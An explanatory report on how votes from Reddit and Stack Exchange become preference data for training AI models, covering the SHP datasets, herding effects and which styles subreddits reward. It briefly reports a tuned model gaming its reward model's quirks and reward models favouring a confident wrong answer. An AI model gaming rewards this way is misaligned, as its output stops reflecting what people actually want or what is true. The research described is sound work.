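# Whose norms AI models learn when alignment data comes from particular online communities

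## From community votes to a trained model: the basic steps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers shape how these models answer partly with records of which of two answers someone preferred. Some of these records come from online communities whose members vote on posts, such as Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and Reddit's forums, called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own topic, rules, moderators and voters. Other records come from websites where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. AI researchers have trained models on votes since at least 2021 because votes are plentiful and cost little to collect, but voters disagree about what makes a good answer.

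Two Reddit communities favour different answers to the question "Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?" Voters on r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit for simple explanations, favour a short answer with an everyday comparison, such as a company that opened too many branches and could no longer pay the guards. Moderators on r/AskHistorians delete answers like that, and voters there prefer a long reply that draws on named historians, explains where they disagree, and perhaps objects to the word "fall". A model should probably learn to give each answer to the readers who want it, but it can only learn this if its training data record which community preferred which answer, and often they don't.

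### The training steps

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic trained a series of models this way on 400 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books. Pretraining data can include forum posts, but only as text, so the model learns how people on a forum write whether or not anyone upvoted their posts.

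A pretrained model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them, so that it answers instead. This training uses only good answers, with no worse ones for comparison.

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked as preferred. Pairs are useful because judging is easier than writing. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, people can often tell which of two poems is better when they could have written neither. On some tasks, pairs also teach a model something that imitation misses. Askell and colleagues trained models both ways and found that the two methods did about equally well where an answer simply passes or fails, as with computer code under test. Comparisons worked much better where answers range from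 worse to better, as summaries do. Popularity on a forum is also a matter of degree.

Next the developer trains a reward model on the pairs. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose the reward model gives the long answer about Rome 1.5 and the short one 0.5. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick the long answer 73% of the time. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. If the next voter picks the long answer, training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the voter picks the short one, training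 moves them closer together, and by a larger amount, because the model had given that choice only a 27% chance. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the choices in the data.

The formula has no term for who made the choices. According to Lambert, the single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and even the layout of the screen. The formula's predictions can still be accurate. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared its percentages with the choices of Anthropic's paid workers and found a very close match for reward models trained on helpfulness alone. They added the condition that the people using the model must resemble the people who supplied the choices.

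The last step is preference tuning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, doesn't need a separate reward model. It applies the same Bradley–Terry formula to the language model, scoring each answer by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since tuning began.

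A language model can be tuned too much against a reward model. Bai and colleagues split their comparison pairs in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a language model against one and scored the results with the other. The scores from the two reward models were similar up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the reward model used for tuning were higher, which suggests the language model had started to score well by matching that reward model's quirks. A slight bias in the votes, such as a preference for long answers, can therefore become a strong habit in the finished model.

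### Who supplies the preferences

Forum members vote on each other's posts, upvoting to thank someone, to agree, to reward a joke or to push a post up the page. Nobody asks them which answer is more helpful, and developers collect the vote totals afterwards. When two answers are paired for comparison, both usually come from people, and the voters often know the forum's habits well.

Chatbot users also vote on answers. On Arena, a public site that began as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two models and picks one or declares a tie. OpenAI collects similar choices in ChatGPT by sometimes showing a user two answers side by side. These people judge answers to their own questions, but they are hardly a community because they have no moderators or common topic. Developers still value their choices. According to Lambert, Arena was earning revenue at a rate of about $100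 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such comparisons to companies.

Paid annotators follow instructions, but those instructions can lack detail. Bai and colleagues hired workers through the online job platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork, told them to pick the more helpful and honest of two answers, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. Early on, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers vetted workers on how well they wrote, not on which answers they chose. When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the examples themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a separate task, they asked workers to pick the *more harmful* answer, so being chosen counted against an answer. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote pages of guidance on how to rank answers for InstructGPT,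 a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Annotators, then, still apply their own standards when they are paid and given instructions. Twenty people did most of the work on Anthropic's early data and defined the key word for themselves, so the data also reflected the taste of a small group, which had no name or public rules.

### What a vote shows

A community norm is a standard, written or unwritten, that a group shares for what to approve or reject in a particular place. On r/AskHistorians, moderators enforce a written rule that answers must be in-depth. On a gaming forum, the norms about which jokes are welcome are unwritten, and newcomers learn them by getting downvoted. A model's character is the tone, values and habits of judgement it shows across many topics, wherever it is used. For example, caution is part of a model's character if it hedges about medicine, cooking and tax law alike.

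What a community rewards can also differ from what its members believe. Someone can upvote a funny answer while knowing it is wrong, and many members never vote. Lambert cites two economists who wrote about this problem decades ago: Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, and Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1984 about the preferences people have over their own preferences. A reader may click on every angry thread and sincerely wish for fewer of them, but the data includes only the clicks.

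A high reward also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. They also tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work, using two answers written by researchers. The models gave a much higher score to a fluent, detailed answer with the wrong number of electoral votes than to an admission of not knowing. The test was unusual because the training data held only answers from models, but the mistake is understandable, since the workers had not checked facts much and a confident paragraph looks helpful.

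Readers can use an encyclopedia to correct an error about electoral votes, but they have nothing comparable to look up when deciding whether to skip a sister's wedding. A high vote total for an answer to that question is evidence of what one community approves, and it takes a separate argument to establish whether the community is right.

### What developers have disclosed about forum data

Askell and colleagues gave the fullest public account of a leading developer training on forum votes, and one of the oldest. They built 5.8 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit, treating the answer with more upvotes as "better". They added 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia, where the better text was the version an editor had restored after suspected vandalism. About 70% of all the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network best known for its programming site.

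For Reddit, the researchers chose about fifty subreddits that they believed had the highest-quality data. These included r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians, as well as forums for relationship advice, skincare, personal finance and shower thoughts. The published format for each example includes the post and every commenter's alias but omits the subreddit's name. A reward model trained on these pairs would have had to infer from the text alone which community's standards applied.

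Anthropic trained first on the forum pairs, a stage it called preference model pre-training, and then on the choices of paid workers. Bai and colleagues kept that stage for the reward models behind their 2022 assistant. They had about 160,000 paid comparisons and more than eight million pairs from the public sites, which largely explains the appeal of forum data. Academics have used it too, most visibly in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which draws on Reddit votes.

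Since then, most of the news about forum data has concerned money and access. Reddit has licensed its content to Google and OpenAI in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Its shares fell 21% on July 31, 2026, after it announced no new agreements. A week earlier, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) described a debate inside the company over whether to renew its $60 million deal with Google, whose AI search results take traffic away from the site. Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026) reported that in October Reddit announced it would test showing its pages only to people who log in, partly to stop AI companies from copying them.

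In June 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of copying users' comments without permission to train Claude. O'Brien (2025), in *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*, noted that the complaint cites the 2021 paper and its choice of subreddits, and that Anthropic disputes the claims. According to FindLaw, the complaint also quotes the researchers' sentence about the benefits of training on preference data from Reddit comments. MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot* reports that, by Reddit's account, an Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company had put Reddit on a block list, and that Reddit calls this statement misleading.

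No court has yet decided who is right. In March 2026 a federal judge sent Reddit's case against Anthropic back to a California state court because its five claims go beyond copyright and concern matters such as broken contract terms and users' privacy. Some sentences in the order sound like findings against Anthropic, but *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explained that they rest on allegations the company has not yet had to answer. *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that a second suit, against the AI search company Perplexity and the data scraper SerpApi, can also go ahead.

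We can learn little from these deals and lawsuits about whose norms a model learned. A company with access to Reddit could use the posts as pretraining text, look them up live to answer a user's question, or turn the votes into preference pairs. Only training on preference pairs directly teaches a model what a community approved, and the public reports on the licences do not distinguish between these uses.

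Developers have been replacing some human choices with automatic ones. In late 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers against a list of written principles and its choices replace human labels on harmful content. Some pairs don't need a judge. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without, and marking the lowercase answer as preferred. In mathematics, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. These preferences don't depend on any community's taste. But a community's taste can still influence an LLM judge, a language model that chooses between answers in place of a person, because the model learned what makes a good answer from human writing and, usually, from human preferences.

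As of late 2026, the public does not know which leading models learned from forum votes, which forums those votes came from, or how much weight they had relative to paid annotation and AI feedback. Companies normally keep their instructions to annotators private, and contracts with the firms that supply annotators often forbid releasing the data. Lambert calls preference data the most opaque part of the process and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best of the few open exceptions. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot trace a given behaviour back to the choices that trained it. Researchers who want to know how a particular community's votes affect a model mostly have to build the preference pairs and train the model themselves.

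## How votes are turned into preference labels, and whose votes count

A forum stores a vote total for each answer but no comparisons between answers, so anyone who wants preference pairs has to decide which differences in votes count as preferences. For example, the researchers who built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) published their rules along with the pairs. According to Stanford's dataset card, SHP holds 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits. Each pair consists of a Reddit post that asks something and two comments that reply directly to it.

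### The timing rule

The obvious method is to label the higher-scoring comment as preferred, as Askell and colleagues did with their Reddit data in 2021. But a comment posted earlier has had more time to collect votes, and more people have seen it. The SHP researchers therefore counted a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other one and still scored higher. Since such a comment had less exposure, it probably scored higher because readers liked it more.

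The documentation for *SHP-2* (Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023), a larger successor to the dataset, gives the times and scores for a real pair. In November 2021, someone on the cooking forum r/AskCulinary asked how to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual seeds.

| Comment | Time (UTC) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raspberry stains on a dress will fade within weeks | 16:48:30 | 166 |
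| Try Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue | 16:48:32 | 340 |

The Pectinex comment was posted after the stain comment and scored higher, so it is the preferred answer. If it had been posted two seconds before the stain comment, the same scores would have produced no label, because the researchers could not have ruled out longer visibility as the reason for its lead. A two-second gap makes no difference to who sees which comment, but the rule applies to it just as it does to a gap of two days.

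Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can never win a comparison. If it also has the highest score, it can't lose one either, so it appears in no pair. SHP therefore leaves out the community's favorite answer if it was posted first, even if an expert wrote it and everyone agrees that it is excellent.

(One line in the card's list of selection rules has the condition backwards and requires the preferred comment to be the earlier one. The card's introduction and its definition of the time field both have the later comment winning, as does the raspberry example.)

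The label also leaves out the size of the win. A comment that beats another by 340 to 166 gets the same label as one that wins by 3 to 2. SHP includes the scores, so developers can drop the narrow wins. The researchers tested this filtering on r/AskCulinary. They trained one model only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. It predicted voters' choices better than a model trained on more of the data, even on pairs with fairly close scores.

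### What the filters keep

The researchers first used their own judgement to pick subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions, value helpful answers and rely on something more objective than personal experience. By that standard, they included r/askscience but not r/AskAmericans. They also wanted forums with good moderation and rules against harassment. SHP therefore reflects large, orderly forums about knowledge and skills, and has little from places where people mainly swap experiences.

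Voters also influenced which questions were included. For each subreddit, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts. A post needed a score of at least 10, so a common but dull problem that got few upvotes was unlikely to be included.

Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded everything that 309 volunteers did on Reddit for a year. The volunteers voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the post nor its comments. This casts more doubt on votes for posts, which supply the questions in preference data, than on votes for comments, which supply the answers, because people who vote on a comment usually have its text in front of them.

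Each comment in SHP needed a score of at least 2, which means at least one more upvote than downvotes, because Reddit comments start at 1. This filter removes answers that voters rejected, along with answers that nobody noticed. Every pair therefore compares two comments that the community liked, one more than the other. The training data leaves out answers that physicists on r/AskPhysics voted down, although those would be useful examples of what the forum considers wrong.

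The researchers also excluded comments by moderators, by deleted accounts and by the person who asked the question. The asker can still vote, but that vote counts the same as anyone else's. If someone whose cake collapsed tries three suggestions and finds that only the least popular one works, their vote will barely change the totals.

Moderators' judgement still enters the data, because a comment they delete can't collect votes. The answers that survive on r/AskHistorians all meet the forum's standard for depth, so a reward model trained on comparisons between them can learn which in-depth answers readers preferred without learning that an answer has to be in-depth. On a forum with lighter moderation, shallow answers stay up, and the data include readers' votes on them. So the more strictly moderators enforce a norm, the less a model can learn about it from votes. Supervised fine-tuning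 on the surviving answers would teach the norm better, since the model would train only on answers that comply.

Where a commenter had turned some words into a link, the SHP researchers kept the words and removed the web address. Voters could see that a claim had a source and open it, but the text used to train a model on SHP often has no sign of that source. The researchers also warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one.

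### How much each subreddit counts

The 18 subreddits contribute very different numbers of pairs. These are some of the largest and smallest:

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of SHP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/AskEngineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| r/AskCulinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| r/AskBaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
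| r/askscience | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| r/AskHistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| r/AskSocialScience | 3,041 | 0.8% |

If a developer gives every pair equal weight in training, the engineers have nearly 18 times as much influence as the historians. A quarter of the data is about cooking and baking. r/AskScienceFiction, where people answer questions about fictional worlds as if those worlds were real, supplies more pairs than the forums for general science, physics, anthropology and social science combined.

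Each community's share of the pairs depends largely on how many of its comments survive the filters, and nobody decided that engineers should count for so much. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of comments. Four comments can form 6 pairs, and twenty can form 190. The researchers took at most 50 comments from each post to stop a few huge threads from dominating, but 50 comments can still form 1,225 pairs before the timing rule and the other filters apply. Where moderators delete most of the replies, few comments remain to compare. This is probably part of the reason r/AskHistorians has so few pairs. If so, its strictness reduces its influence over the model as well as hiding its rules.

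Developers can correct the imbalance because SHP, unlike the format that Askell and colleagues published, records the subreddit for every pair. They could, for example, draw the same number of pairs from each forum. But that would give r/AskCarGuys as much weight as r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors about their symptoms, and it's not clear why that would be right either. The choice of weights matters because, as the researchers caution, a model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly on an unrelated one.

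### Herding and visibility

On most forums, voters can see how others have voted. The SHP researchers acknowledge that their labels may therefore differ from what people would choose if they voted independently. They cite *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), which reports an experiment on herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes.

The experiment ran for five months on a news discussion site similar to Reddit and covered 101,281 comments, MIT News reported. As soon as a comment appeared, the researchers randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. Observatório da Imprensa reported that they gave 4,049 upvotes and 1,942 downvotes. Because the assignment was random, the comments in each group should have been equally good on average, and any later difference must have come from the added vote.

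One false upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and by the end its score was 25% higher on average. Comments given a false downvote ended up level with those the researchers had left alone, because some readers followed the downvote but others upvoted to correct it. The added votes also drew attention to a comment, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that attention alone could not account for the results, because the share of upvotes rose within the same groups of users. Herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news, so votes from some forums may be much more independent than votes from others.

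A similar experiment on Reddit had nearly the opposite result for comments. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, added random votes to posts and comments over several months and checked the scores four days later. An extra upvote raised posts' final scores by about 11% but did not significantly raise comments' scores on average. An extra downvote cut comments' final scores by 37.4%.

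This is probably because the two sites display comments differently. The site in the 2013 experiment listed comments by time, so a vote could influence readers' opinion of a comment without changing its position. Reddit ranks comments by votes and by default shows only the top 200 in a thread. In a busy thread, one early downvote can push a comment out of sight, and then nobody sees it to offset the downvote. The Reddit experiment's average is somewhat unreliable because a few comments get extremely high scores, but the experiment is still the better guide for SHP because it tested the same site and a similar ranking system.

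SHP's timing rule only partly solves this problem because it accounts for the advantage of arriving early but not for bad luck in the first few minutes. Suppose a baker posts a good answer late in the day and the first reader downvotes it out of irritation. The answer drops down the page, never reaches a score of 2, and is left out of the data. Glenski and Weninger also found that an added vote generally had less effect on a comment if it came half an hour or an hour later, so the first few voters have more influence than later ones.

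Some direct evidence suggests that Reddit scores are a poor measure of what people prefer when they judge alone. In an online game called GuessTheKarma, players chose between two images from Reddit without seeing the scores. Across 400 pairs, the scores did not predict the players' choices very well. Judging images differs from judging engineering advice, though, and no comparable test exists for SHP's answers.

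Since 2013 Reddit has let moderators temporarily hide the scores of new comments, so that people vote on what a comment says without being swayed by earlier votes. This should reduce herding, but it does less to even out visibility, because comments still have to appear in some order and readers are more likely to see those near the top.

### Who votes

Only a small part of a forum's audience votes regularly. Glenski and colleagues followed a group of volunteers and found that, for about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their clicks and page visits. UPI (2013) reported that comments in the 2013 herding experiment received more than 10 million views and 308,515 votes, or roughly three votes per hundred views.

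Some voters come from outside the forum. Reddit's r/all page shows popular posts from every subreddit, including ones the reader has never joined. SHP starts from each forum's most popular posts, which are the most likely to attract outsiders. A vote on a famous r/AskHistorians thread may come from someone who has never read the forum's rules. Reddit has tried to limit the worst cases. Glenski and Weninger describe special links that let outsiders read a thread but not vote in it, so that fans of one baseball team can't follow a link to a rival's forum and downvote everything.

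No survey shows who votes on a particular subreddit, but Pew Research Center has measured who uses Reddit in the United States. Its survey of 5,511 adults in the first half of 2026 found that 25% use the site. Use was more common among people under 30 (40%) than among those 65 and over (6%), and among college graduates (36%) than among people who had not gone beyond high school (12%). It was also more common among Democrats and people who lean Democratic (32%) than among Republicans and people who lean Republican (20%).

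The SHP card uses older Pew research to describe Reddit's users as disproportionately male, Western and English-speaking. Among Americans, 27% of men and 23% of women now use Reddit, a small gap compared with those in age and education. But the votes in SHP are on posts from before 2023, when Reddit's audience was different. Only 18% of American adults used it in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). The people whose votes became labels may have been a narrower group than today's users.

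### Stack Exchange and SHP-2

Stack Exchange is stricter about who can vote than Reddit, where newcomers can vote straight away. Stack Exchange members have traditionally needed 15 points of reputation to upvote and 125 to downvote. They earn most of these points when other members upvote their posts, so existing voters largely decide who else can vote.

Stack Exchange also gives the asker a separate say. Besides voting, the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, usually because it solved the problem. Askell and colleagues used both signals when they built their Stack Exchange pairs. They calculated a score for each answer:

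score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with 15 upvotes scores 4, because adding 1 to the votes gives 16, which is 2⁴. An accepted answer with only 7 upvotes also scores 4, with 3 points for the votes and 1 for the acceptance. The asker's approval therefore counts about as much as doubling everyone else's votes. This seems sensible for a question about a crashing program, since the asker knows whether the crashes stopped. It is less obviously right for a question about which programming language is best, since the asker may accept the answer they hoped for.

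Voters on Stack Exchange can see who wrote each answer, along with the writer's reputation and badges. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, tried to measure how much this sways them. Well-known members may get more votes because they write better answers, so the researchers looked for factors that affected, say, a member's badges but were otherwise unrelated to the votes on an answer. Using these, they estimated that gold badges had 1.6 to 2.2 times as much effect as an ordinary statistical analysis suggested. An answer's starting position had up to 1.9 times as much effect, and early votes only about half as much. The strength of each effect differed between communities.

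A timing rule can't correct for reputation. A well-known member's answer, posted six hours late, may outscore a better one partly because readers recognise the name. Because the answer was late, its higher score then looks like especially good evidence of quality.

Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless extended the same rule to Stack Exchange in *SHP-2*, which has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. They didn't include the accepted mark, so the data again lacks the asker's verdict. But they kept Stack Exchange answers with negative scores, reasoning that voters there usually downvote answers for being wrong rather than abusive. The Stack Exchange data therefore includes answers that a community rejected, while the Reddit data still has only answers with a score of at least 2.

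Many of the preference labels in *SHP-2* may rest on very few votes. In one pair from the Academia site, a researcher asks what to say if a paper's author wants to know whether they were its anonymous reviewer. The first answer, with a score of 2, says it's fine to tell the truth. The second, posted more than six hours later, has a score of 5. It recommends following the example of a physicist who reviewed a paper by Einstein, later talked to him about the error in it, and apparently never admitted to having been the reviewer. A margin of three votes makes discretion the preferred answer. Unless a developer weights the pairs differently, this pair counts as much in training as the one about the raspberry enzyme, which had a margin of 174 points.

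## Which styles and tones different communities reward

A reward model trained on forum votes learns to favor whatever the winning answers have in common. Voters almost everywhere on Reddit like jokes and clear writing. Other features are contested, meaning that one group rewards them and another penalizes them. Among subreddits, these can include a warm tone or a story from the writer's own life.

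### What most communities reward

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, looked for values that many subreddits share. They took 16,000 comments that scored in the top 5% of their subreddit, 100 from each of 80 subreddits in 2016 and another 100 from each in 2022. They showed OpenAI's model GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit. They told the model that the comment had many upvotes and asked for up to three keywords to explain why. After merging similar keywords, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. (Each total includes a category for comments that GPT-4o thought deserved downvotes, so there are really 63 and 71.)

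Humour and relatability were the only values that appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits in both years. Concision did so only in 2016. In 2022, r/legaladvice was the only subreddit of the 80 where humour didn't appear. Values such as empathy, nostalgia, helpfulness and a critical perspective were common but far from universal. Most of the others appeared in fewer than a quarter of the subreddits (47 values in 2016 and 49 in 2022). Resilience, for example, appeared in seven. Some absences match the forums' written rules. "Guidance" didn't appear in r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, which both restrict advice, and "personal" didn't appear in r/legaladvice or r/science, which ban personal anecdotes.

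Two people checked 160 of the comments and agreed with 77% of the values GPT-4o named. They disagreed with each other most about "relatable", one of the two values found nearly everywhere. A more serious problem is that the researchers extracted values only from highly upvoted comments. People also joke in comments that nobody upvotes, so humour may be on the list because it is common across Reddit, not because voters reward it.

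Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, compared popular posts with unpopular ones, but did not study comments. Their data covered 11 million posts from 100 subreddits in mid-2020, and they compared posts within the same subreddit by writers with similar records. A post that was one standard deviation more readable had 40% higher odds of reaching the top quarter of scores. Posts with many questions had 29% lower odds, and hostile language cut the odds by about 5%. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" cut them by about 3%, a small reduction that affects writers who admit doubt, even though doing so is often honest.

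The researchers also read the written rules of five subreddits where their models predicted votes especially well. The rules covered civility, formatting and clear titles, but almost never mentioned the other features that won votes, such as specific numbers or explanations of causes. A developer who gave a model only the written rules would therefore leave out much of what voters like.

### Changing one attribute at a time

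Two communities' tastes are hard to compare using only the comments people have written. Nearly all the comments on r/askscience, where people put questions to scientists, are serious, while those on its parody, r/shittyaskscience, are mostly sarcastic. There are too few sarcastic comments on the original and serious ones on the parody to see how each community's voters treat them.

To separate the effect of style from that of content, Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ValueScope*, had a language model rewrite comments. It wrote five versions of each comment along one scale, for example from "very toxic" to "very supportive", while keeping the content the same. The researchers discarded the rewrites that read badly or changed the meaning, which were a third of the total. For each subreddit, they trained another model on real votes and used it to predict the score of the original and of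 each rewrite. If the predicted score rises from 2 for an original "ty!" to 5 for the rewrite "thank you", they attribute the 3 points to formality.

Nobody voted on the rewrites, so the results are only as reliable as the models' predictions. Given two real comments, the models picked the higher-scoring one about 74% of the time.

The researchers applied this method to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, and found different norms even among forums on the same topic. Voters on r/askscience favoured serious, supportive comments, and they preferred supportive comments more strongly than voters on the parody forum did. In the political subreddits, formal and neutral comments had similar predicted scores, but scores fell steeply as the wording became casual.

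Park and colleagues found that all 13 subreddits preferred supportive comments to toxic ones. In their study of 80 subreddits, Goyal and colleagues also scored real comments for politeness, agreement and support. Among subreddits with a statistically significant result, warmer comments were *less* likely to be highly upvoted in 76% of them in 2016 and 82% in 2022. Both results can be true because Park and colleagues compared kinder and nastier versions of the same comment, while Goyal and colleagues compared different comments. A very polite comment is often just "thanks, that helps", which voters can ignore even if they prefer a kind correction to a rude one.

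### How PrefPalette builds a community's profile

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) extended the rewriting method to 19 attributes and tested it on 45 subreddits. Nine describe style: formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humour and empathy. The other ten are basic human values from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security, power, achievement and benevolence.

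The researchers started with 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits. For each attribute, a large language model rewrote these comments at five levels of intensity. The researchers then trained a small model for each attribute to tell which of two rewrites showed more of that attribute, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use. On rewrites held out of training, these models were right at least 98% of the time.

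The rewrites are meant to differ in only one attribute, but they sometimes differ in others too. In the researchers' published example for supportiveness, the neutral version is 18 words long, the most hostile 57 and the most supportive 49. A model trained on rewrites like these could learn about length as well as supportiveness.

Next, the researchers trained a preference model on the subreddits' votes. For each comment, the model gives each of the 19 attributes a positive weight. The weights add up to 1, so equal weights would be about 0.05 each. The model uses these weights to combine the outputs of the 19 small models, adds the result to its own representation of the post and comment, and predicts how well the comment will do. When a prediction is wrong, training shifts the weights towards attributes that would have improved it. A community's profile is the average of the weights across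 its comments.

These are some of the contrasts:

| Attribute | Highest weight | Lowest weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | r/AskHistorians | r/NoStupidQuestions |
| Sarcasm | r/MaliciousCompliance | r/HighQualityGifs |
| Supportiveness | r/raisedbynarcissists | r/DiWHY |
| Directness | r/awfuleverything | r/AskHistorians |
| Achievement | r/nottheonion | r/RoastMe |

Several of these results are what a regular reader would guess. On r/MaliciousCompliance, people tell stories about following foolish orders to the letter. r/raisedbynarcissists is a support group for people with abusive parents, and r/DiWHY makes fun of home-made projects. Other results are harder to explain. Tradition is one of the two most important attributes on r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak, self-deprecating jokes, and empathy is one of the top two on r/dataisbeautiful, a forum for charts.

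Every weight is positive, so the weights also don't show whether voters like or dislike an attribute. A high weight for sarcasm means only that sarcasm helps predict the votes.

To find the direction of a preference, the researchers checked whether comments with more of an attribute got higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.12 on r/AskHistorians and −0.06 on r/HighQualityGifs. Both are weak. Even at 0.12, length accounts for only between 1% and 2% of the variation in scores. Length probably matters more on r/AskHistorians than this correlation indicates, because moderators have already deleted the short answers. For three other attributes, four people each compared 100 pairs of r/AskHistorians comments. The strongest correlation was 0.10, for stimulation, which could easily be chance with only 100 pairs. The researchers reported no such check for sarcasm on r/MaliciousCompliance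 or supportiveness on r/raisedbynarcissists, so the weights are the only evidence for those two contrasts.

PrefPalette predicts votes well. On average, it picked the higher-scoring comment in 84.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues describe this 27-percentage-point difference as a 46.6% improvement relative to GPT-4o's score. Most of the difference comes from training on votes, which GPT-4o had not done for this task. An ordinary reward model trained on the same kind of data reached 80.9%, and *ValueScope*, a method that also uses the time of posting, reached 83.7%. The 19 attributes added about one point to ValueScope's result.

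PrefPalette's accuracy also fell over time. It was trained on data from 2022, and it was right only 69.3% of the time on comments from January 2023. Some of what it had learned evidently reflected that year's threads rather than lasting norms.

### Features that win votes in one place and lose them in another

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of contested features. Its dataset contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. Half of the comments were in the top 5% for their subreddit and half were below the 70th percentile. A model had to tell the two groups apart. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, so they reflect these communities as they were about ten years ago.

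The researchers trained a simple model for each subreddit on measurable features of the text, then calculated how far each group of features pushed its predictions up or down on average:

| Feature | Raised predicted approval | Lowered predicted approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polite, agreeing or supportive language | Advice (+0.121) | Gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048), politics (−0.029) |
| "I" and "me" | Advice (+0.098) | Science (−0.070), Q&A (−0.066) |
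| Asking questions | Q&A (+0.049), science (+0.036) | Advice (−0.067), politics (−0.035) |
| Words for reasoning and certainty | Advice (+0.013) | Politics (−0.037), science (−0.023) |

According to these averages, the comment "I had the same problem last year, and I'm sorry you're dealing with it" has two advantages on an advice forum and two disadvantages on a science forum. Communities differed less on readability, which helped comments in most of them, as it did posts.

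These are correlations from a fairly weak model, and each average covers three different subreddits. r/legaladvice, one of the advice forums, bans personal anecdotes, so the result for "I" may not describe it well.

The researchers' best model, ModernBERT, did almost as well when trained on all 15 communities together as when trained on each one separately, even though some features predict high scores in one community and low scores in another. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random highly upvoted comment above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5. ModernBERT scored 0.73 with pooled training and an average of 0.74 with separate training. The gap was larger for logistic regression, a much simpler method, which scored 0.65 with pooled training and 0.69 with separate training.

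The pooled ModernBERT probably did so well because it could often infer where a comment came from. A comment about mortgage rates is likely to be from r/personalfinance, and the model can apply that forum's standards without being given its name. The pooled model also had 15 times as much data.

Local training made a bigger difference in Goyal and colleagues' study of posts, where the models saw only measurements of the text. The pooled model scored 0.65, and the local models averaged 0.73. The local models did best on forums with a distinctive way of writing, such as r/nosleep, which hosts horror stories told as if they were true. They did worse than the pooled model on meme forums such as r/PrequelMemes, probably because people there vote on the picture.

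### What models miss when they haven't trained on the votes

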